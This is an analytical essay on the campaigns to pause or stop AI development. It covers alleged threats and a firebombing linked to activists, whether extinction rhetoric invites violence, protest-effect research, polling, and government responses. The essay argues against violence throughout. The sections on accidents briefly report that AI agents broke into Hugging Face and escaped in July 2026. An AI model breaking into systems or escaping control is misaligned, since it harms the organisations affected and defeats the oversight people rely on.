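Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she "kicked them out," referring to Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. In November 2025, Stop AI itself broke with Kirchner. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces the group's public statement, which accused him of assaulting another member who had refused to give him access to funds. The group also said he had renounced nonviolence.

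Kirchner, a 27-year-old electrical engineer, told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He then disappeared, and his friends warned the police that OpenAI's employees were in danger. Callers said he had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack followed. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* said it was still unclear whether Kirchner had made the threats. Shortly before the lockdown, he had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

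He was still missing in July 2026, so no court has tested these accusations.

Stop AI deserves some credit for publicly accusing its own founder, Kirchner, even though this was bound to embarrass the group. PauseAI had already removed him for wanting to break the law, and Stop AI then removed him over violence. Each expulsion protected the group's reputation but left Kirchner with fewer people who might have talked him out of something worse.

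### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old student from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors accuse him of the attack and say he told security guards that he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document listing AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

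Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life, and that he also faces two federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had no desire to harm anyone. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At his first hearing, the judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

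On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial. His lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. The charges remain unproven.

Days after the firebombing, someone reportedly fired a shot at the same house. Nobody has established a link between the two incidents.

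The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) found six long posts about AI that Moreno-Gama wrote from January to March. One of them, "A Eulogy for Man", warned of human extinction and asked readers to follow the spirit of a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. Ward says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

He had also been in contact with both protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, he wrote that midnight was near and it was "time to actually act", and a moderator replied that PauseAI would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. It banned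 him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine there after a ban. PauseAI stopped the deletion when it realised investigators might need them.

Some months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he received a firm yes and never posted there again. Both groups condemned the attack.

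The Decoder's headline called him a likely "Pause AI follower". That is loosely true, since he followed PauseAI's discussions, but it doesn't show that the group encouraged him. The evidence published so far suggests that moderators in both places discouraged him.

### Do predictions of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the campaigners' rhetoric. She told Fortune that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radical without anyone telling them to attack, and she does not claim that Elmore advocates violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes a similar argument from Kirchner's words. He reportedly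 thought almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

A frightened person could get from such a prediction to an attack in four steps:

1. If the AI companies continue, they will probably kill everyone.
2. Lawful campaigning will not stop them in time.
3. Violence against a few people is justified if nothing else can save everyone.
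4. An attack would make extinction less likely.

Many campaigners assert the first premise, and some come close to the second. Stop AI once suggested that AGI might be a year away, and Kaufmyn's necessity defence required her to argue that she had no adequate legal alternative, though she used it only to justify sitting in front of a door. The third premise resembles the ordinary principle that people may use force to defend others. But the law normally allows such force only against an immediate attack, and a chief executive asleep at home is not attacking anyone. Most campaigners would reject the third premise for that reason alone.

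The fourth premise is false even if one accepts the other three. If Altman died, OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, who would have the same models and data centres, and its competitors would carry on. The attack would also alienate the people whose help a halt requires, such as legislators and AI company employees, and would give governments a reason to investigate campaigners instead of companies.

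A person who is terrified of extinction should be especially afraid of discrediting the campaign against it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of extinction at 50% without a treaty and 5% with one. If an attack on a chief executive made a treaty one percentage point less likely, it would raise the chance of extinction by 0.45 percentage points, which is equivalent to 36 million deaths on average in a world of about eight billion people. The attacker would need some reason to think that losing that executive lowered the danger by more than this.

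This reply won't persuade someone who thinks a treaty has no chance, because that person believes there is nothing left to lose. Despair about lawful methods may therefore be more dangerous than a high estimate of the risk. A campaigner who says extinction is likely but governments can still prevent it encourages a potential attacker much less than one who says it is already too late. A calculation is also unlikely to persuade someone in acute psychosis, which is how Ward describes her client. So PauseAI and Stop AI are wise to forbid violence outright, and not only on the grounds that it would fail.

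Critics also object when campaigners discuss the use of force by governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, and MIRI's draft treaty would permit this as a last resort. A government enforcing a published agreement after warnings and sanctions is very different from a private person with a petrol bomb, but readers who remember only that a well-known writer wanted to bomb data centres may miss the difference.

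The evidence that rhetoric causes violence is thin. More than 136,000 people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and two people who feared extinction are accused of violence or threats. Belief in the danger is therefore a very poor predictor of who will become violent, although a single attacker could do terrible harm. Some violence has other motives, and silence about extinction would not have prevented it. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note that read "no data centres", according to Omni.

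The heads of AI companies, including Altman, have also warned of extinction, so if such predictions are incitement, theirs are too. According to The Decoder, Altman linked the attack to a critical magazine profile and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He asked people in the industry to tone down their rhetoric.

If AI might kill everyone, people need to know, so it is unreasonable to demand that campaigners stay silent. They can still avoid inventing deadlines or claiming certainty. They can also avoid calling individuals murderers, as a Stop AI protester did to Neil Buddy Shah. Unlike a forecast of danger, that kind of insult gives frightened people a specific person to target.

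In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement, hired John Sherman, the host of the podcast *For Humanity*, to work on public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when critics drew attention to earlier remarks in which he had talked about people burning down AI laboratories. Although he had not attacked anyone, an organisation that wants legislators to listen evidently could not keep a spokesman who had spoken that way.

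PauseAI argues that organised campaigns make violence less likely, because without them there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, likewise told Fortune that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case supports it only partly. He used the forums of two peaceful organisations but took no further part in either. When Stop AI told him that violent talk would get him banned, he left, and its moderators could no longer see what he was thinking. Someone who asks about violence may need a private conversation as well as a refusal.

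Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, wants people to distinguish groups that seek to destroy technology violently from groups that ask for regulation or a pause. He points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed machines that disrupted their lives, turned to violence after others ignored their complaints. He thinks dismissing AI's opponents could also lead to violence, but says it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

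### What radicals do for moderates

A *radical flank effect* occurs when a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. Moderates may gain support because they look reasonable beside the radicals, or they may lose it because the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, to test whether a radical group helps or harms moderates in the same movement. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied how radical a second group's tactics and demands were. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, but not when it made radical demands. The radical tactics made the moderates seem less radical by contrast, so participants identified with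 them more.

Because participants were randomly assigned a description to read, the experiments are good evidence that the radical tactics caused the difference. But the descriptions clearly separated the two groups, and participants gave their opinions immediately. Outside an experiment, many people hear about the radicals and never learn that the moderates exist. Saying you support a group is also much easier than joining it or changing your vote.

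Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group. Because the protest was real, the study is closer to what PauseAI would want to know, but it is weaker evidence that the protest caused the change. The study had no comparison group that the news could not reach, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. People who were becoming more interested in the climate for another reason might have both noticed the protest and warmed to Friends of the Earth.

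The radicals themselves may lose support. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that carried them out, partly because observers identified less with the protesters. This is a problem for Stop AI, which hopes its blockades will eventually attract millions of people. A blockade could reduce support for Stop AI while making PauseAI more attractive.

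Research on violence is less encouraging for radicals, though the findings are mixed. Simpson and his colleagues counted property destruction and violence among radical tactics, so their results do not show that violence always reduces support for moderates. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, whereas violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. To check whether the violence had caused this shift, he compared places where rain had and had not kept people off the streets, since the weather is unrelated to how a county votes.

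Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often, which they think is mainly because far more people are willing to join them. Some movements may turn to violence only where peaceful methods have already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Overthrowing a dictator also differs from regulating a company. But the point about participation applies easily to AI, because few people who would march past an AI company's office would help to burn it.

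Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of protests about AI.

### Should PauseAI keep its distance from Stop AI?

If the climate results also apply to AI protests, Stop AI's blockades probably help PauseAI slightly, as long as people can tell the two groups apart. PauseAI's refusal to work with Stop AI makes that easier, and its criticism may help too. So Fournes could be right to keep his distance from Stop AI but wrong that direct action is "extremely counterproductive".

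PauseAI and Stop AI are hard to tell apart, however. Their names are almost the same, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Fortune called them both "anti-AI groups" in a single headline. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, so the public had a familiar group to compare the radicals with. Most people don't know PauseAI well enough to make that comparison. When members of both groups join the same march, as they did in San Francisco in late 2026, the march is larger but the groups are harder to distinguish.

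A flank effect also depends on people hearing about the radical act, so a blockade that few people hear about can't do much for PauseAI's reputation. Gazetteer SF judges that Stop AI has struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, despite growing public anger about data centres.

Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban probably helps PauseAI less than Stop AI's tactics do. Simpson and colleagues did not find that radical demands make moderate ones look modest, although some campaigners expect a call for a ban to have that effect on a pause. Kirchner offered a possible reason before his disappearance. A Stop AI press release quoted him as saying that PauseAI might seem radical to people in technology but not to the general public, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether". If he was right, most voters would see little difference between the two demands.

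These studies measured what ordinary people think, so they are a poor guide to how legislators or AI company employees would react. An employee who has had to shelter in place may be less willing to talk to campaigners. But 330 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by the end of its first day, less than four months after the attack on Altman's home. The attack evidently did not stop employees from voicing concern about AI, although the letter asked for something much milder than a halt. Donors may be more easily frightened. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune, and PauseAI would suffer quickly if the institute withdrew over an association with violence.

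Participants in the experiments knew that the radicals belonged to another group. PauseAI has much less to gain from any contrast with violent people, because after the attack on Altman's home it had to explain why the suspect had been on its server. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Fortune that she then had to divide her time between that work and answering questions about a man who, she said, had never had an official role. She felt people were smearing her organisation.

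PauseAI therefore has good reason to treat Stop AI differently from people who attack others. It can refuse to organise with Stop AI and criticise its blockades while still acknowledging that Stop AI forbids violence. Someone who finds PauseAI too slow might go to Stop AI, where Sizemore would at least offer them a peaceful way to act. But Kirchner's case suggests that a group willing to break some laws may attract people who will go further. There are too few cases to tell which happens more often.

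## What has the campaigning achieved so far?

By early December 2026, no government had limited the training of frontier models. Measured against their own demands, the campaigns have failed so far. They have had more success in making people notice the danger and getting prominent people to repeat the warning.

| Demand | Main campaigners | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | No laboratory paused, and many models have since passed GPT-4 |
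| Conditional pause by all the leading companies | Stop the AI Race | No joint pause, though OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some work |
| Pause or cap on training by treaty | PauseAI, MIRI | The United States and China are discussing AI's risks, but neither has offered to stop |
| Ban on superintelligence | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute | Bills in Washington and London, neither close to passing |
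| Permanent ban on AGI and destruction of existing models | Stop AI | No government supports it |

### Attention and endorsements

PauseAI's marches have had more publicity than their size would suggest. Da Rui and Fournes report that newspapers including The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian illustrated articles about public worry over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause. These pictures could easily lead readers to think that most worried people want one. The newspapers were already writing about the worry, so the marches illustrated the coverage but didn't prompt it. In November, Yeni Şafak likewise presented the London march as following a series of incidents and warnings from inside the industry.

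Influential people now express alarm more openly. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September that she favoured more caution with the most powerful models. A United Nations scientific panel warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI's capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

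People who voice this kind of alarm don't necessarily support a halt, as Hubinger's job shows. Some politicians do call for one, including the 70 British parliamentarians who wrote to the prime minister and the American representative Yassamin Ansari, but most of them lack the power to impose it.

### What the polls measure

Most American voters already wanted AI development to slow down in August 2023, three months after PauseAI's first protest. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 72% told the pollster YouGov they preferred slower development. The same year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of 2,407 Americans supported an open statement by experts about AI. A handful of protesters can't have created these majorities, although the experts' letters and ChatGPT's sudden fame may have contributed.

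Opinion has probably not moved much since. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, while 19% were satisfied with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. In September, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

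Those last three figures add up to 99%, so the September poll must have recorded almost no one as unsure. If the unsure people in Pew's February poll had split like everyone else, its 63% would have been 75%. The two polls are hard to compare because their wording differed, but they give no sign that the summer's accidents made more people want AI to slow down.

Support for a halt falls when the question offers an alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked people whether they supported a pause that "some experts have proposed", and four times as many were in favour as against. In a Public First poll for Politico, people in six countries chose between a pause and continued development for its benefits. A pause still came first, but by a much smaller margin, according to the Ukrainian-language site IrtaFax. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*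 reported that very few Americans wanted to stop development altogether when they could choose a slowdown instead.

People seem to worry more about superintelligence than about "more powerful AI". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. An even larger share supported the bill from Sanders and Casar in a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. But the survey asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so we can't tell which of them people supported.

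A poll's sponsor matters too. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll that the institute paid for shortly before launching its call for a prohibition. In it, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. They could have meant a pause followed by slow development, but some probably just agreed with anything that sounded careful.

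| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025; 1,509 American adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025; American adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
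| Data for Progress | September 2026; over 1,300 likely American voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% opposed |
| Public First | September 2026; over 2,000 people in each of six countries | A choice between pausing and continuing work on more powerful AI | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for continuing |
| CBS News and YouGov | September 2026; 2,051 Americans | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Slow it; very few wanted to stop it |
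| Bryson Gillette | October 2026; American voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, tested the effect of wording in June 2026 by asking 1,007 likely voters whether to ban a local data centre. The ban drew 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards, with 47% preferring to let it be built, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Support for some form of oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across all eight wordings tested. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment and reject both an outright ban and unrestricted deployment.

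Campaigners can fairly say that the public wants AI to slow down and wants the government to control it. Many people also accept a pause, and in some polls most do. But campaigners can't claim that most people prefer a halt to strict regulation, because polls that offered a milder option found the opposite.

The Public First poll also gives a rough test of whether campaigning changes opinion. PauseAI has well-established chapters in Britain, France and Germany, and a much newer one in Spain. But support for a pause differed by less than six percentage points across the six countries polled, which included all four of these. Campaigns may have raised support everywhere, since ideas cross borders, but a strong local chapter doesn't seem to make a large difference.

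### Do voters care enough to change their vote?

In the November 2026 elections, hardly anyone chose a candidate mainly because of AI. AI came last in a survey by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

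CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in its exit poll called AI data centres a major factor. This is compatible with the previous result, because voters who can name only one issue will choose grocery prices, but many will, if asked, still agree that data centres mattered. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug makers.

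PauseAI's plan depends on politicians believing that voters will remember AI at the next election. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a contest, 1% of them decide on AI alone, and two-thirds of those prefer the candidate who supports a pause. That candidate gains 2,000 votes and loses 1,000, a net gain of 1,000 that would decide only a very close race. The real advantage could be smaller, because Buchanan's 1% probably includes people angry about data centres or jobs who have no opinion on superintelligence.

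About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but few people thought either party would handle it better than the other. A candidate from either party could still gain by taking up the issue. Campaigners would have to make AI matter more to people who already agree with them, rather than change minds.

### What governments have done

The existing binding restrictions do not stop companies from training new models. Texas has paused data centre construction, and the American government banned Fable, an Anthropic model.

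On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, so the accord falls short of what the public wanted, even leaving aside a halt.

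Some American states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold to define the systems whose development would have to stop. The EU has meanwhile delayed other parts of the Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the rules on high-risk uses of AI.

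None of these laws stops companies from building more powerful models. A company can train a model with ten times the compute of its last one and still comply, as long as it writes a safety plan, hires an auditor and reports whatever goes wrong. To halt development, someone would need the power to refuse permission before training begins and to keep refusing for as long as the danger lasts. The European Commission comes closest because it can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

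Even a binding rule needs someone able to enforce it. Pi and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that did not comply with European privacy fines and had no offices or assets in the EU to seize. Large AI companies have much more to lose in Europe. Audit and disclosure laws could also make a later halt easier, because governments would already have inspectors, incident reports and some idea of what each company is training.

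The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China has produced less than its name suggests. The White House announced it in September, with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

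Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

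The incident channel slightly resembles an early stage of MIRI's plan, in which the two countries would warn each other of large training runs. But a warning about an accident comes afterward, whereas MIRI wants the countries to give notice before training begins. Trump has also said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and a treaty that capped training would fit that description.

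### Can the campaigns claim credit?

PauseAI's most ambitious claim, made by da Rui and Fournes, is that its February 2026 conference led Brando Benifei to suggest adding conditional limits on development to a European code of practice. The suggestion restricts nobody until the code changes. Benifei had worked on AI law for years and may already have had the idea. If the conference did persuade him, the credit might belong to Stuart Russell, who gave the keynote, though PauseAI could reasonably answer that it had invited Russell. A similar proposal from Benifei before February would count strongly against PauseAI's claim. The claim would be better supported if Benifei said he got the idea at the conference, or if a draft of his proposal followed the conference's wording.

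PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Google DeepMind is a better example of campaigning that may have worked, because it asked for something specific, and Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later. TIME's article about the letter was the first to establish that the institute had not been able to test the previous model before its release, which gave DeepMind an obvious reason to avoid a second embarrassment. But the institute may have been negotiating for access anyway, and DeepMind may have thought a more capable model needed more testing. If the two sides agreed on access before August, the letter did not cause it, but if DeepMind changed its plans in the weeks after the article, the letter probably mattered. It would also help to know whether companies that received no such letter gave the institute more access that autumn.

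Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat getting a promise fulfilled as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. DeepMind's later releases are therefore better evidence of whether it keeps its promises than Gemini 3 Pro alone. Even if PauseAI deserves all the credit for the safety test, it has not won a pause.

Opponents of data centres can point to two governors who became more sceptical of them as the election approached, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, took this as a sign of growing public resistance but admitted that he had not seen the governors' private polling. Both states also had practical reasons to worry about electricity. If the private polls turned against data centres before the governors did, Mamo is probably right. Abbott still lost his election, so his example may not encourage other politicians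 to yield to opponents.

### Did accidents do more than campaigners?

The sequence of events suggests that accidents have influenced companies and governments more than campaigning has. For more than three years, campaigners asked companies to pause, and no leading company did. Within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training. By the end of September, Amodei had called for a slower pace, Altman had agreed with him, and the White House had its accord and its dialogue with China. In Britain, a cyberattack and a warning from government scientists seem to have influenced Burnham more than ControlAI's briefings did.

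The effect of an accident may not last, though. A company no longer needs to pause once it has fixed its systems, which may be why OpenAI's August pause was so short.

Campaigners influenced what some politicians proposed after the agents escaped in July. By then, ControlAI had already helped Alex Sobel draft the shutdown amendment, and Sanders already had his data centre bill. Both men proposed bans on superintelligence in September. Without campaigners, legislators might well have treated the break-in as an ordinary computer security failure and asked for better passwords and firewalls.

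Governments and AI companies borrowed much less from the campaigners. Neither the White House accord nor the incident channel with China includes anything like the limits on training that campaigners want. The companies' offer of outside evaluators overlaps with what a pause would need, but is hard to trace to any campaign. Amodei and many of his colleagues had worried about losing control of AI long before PauseAI existed, having learned the arguments from the same researchers who inspired the campaigners. Those arguments could have led to both the campaigns and the companies' response to the accidents.

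The companies' internal records could show which explanation is right, but the public hasn't seen any. If the companies mostly discussed new laws and angry voters in August, campaigners probably added to the pressure. If they mostly discussed lawsuits and the risk of another escape, the accident was probably enough on its own.

The accidents also helped the campaigns. PauseAI's volunteer applications doubled after the Hugging Face break-in, although polls showed no clear rise in the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast. The news seems to have made people who were already worried more willing to act.

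### The nuclear test ban and the DNA moratorium

The campaign against nuclear testing also grew after an accident. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Millions of people in Japan signed petitions. In the United States, scientists collected children's milk teeth and found radioactive strontium from the tests in them, which gave parents a reason to care. In November 1961, about 50,000 American women demonstrated on a single day.

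In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). Other explanations are that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers less than a year earlier, and that each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, so neither had to admit inspectors.

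The 1963 test ban treaty removed most of the fallout, but countries kept their bombs and continued testing underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Voters had worried mainly about radioactive milk, and many stopped protesting once that danger receded. A government could satisfy most opponents of AI in the same way, by dealing with electricity bills and escaped AI agents while companies went on training larger models.

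Biologists achieved a moratorium without a mass movement. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume.

The 2023 open letter asked for something similar and failed. Berg and his colleagues worked in the field and were giving up their own experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product. The delay was also short and had a clear purpose. Most people who signed the 2023 letter had no frontier model to stop training. Amodei and Altman are closer to Berg's position, but they have competitors, customers and investors who have already paid for the next model.
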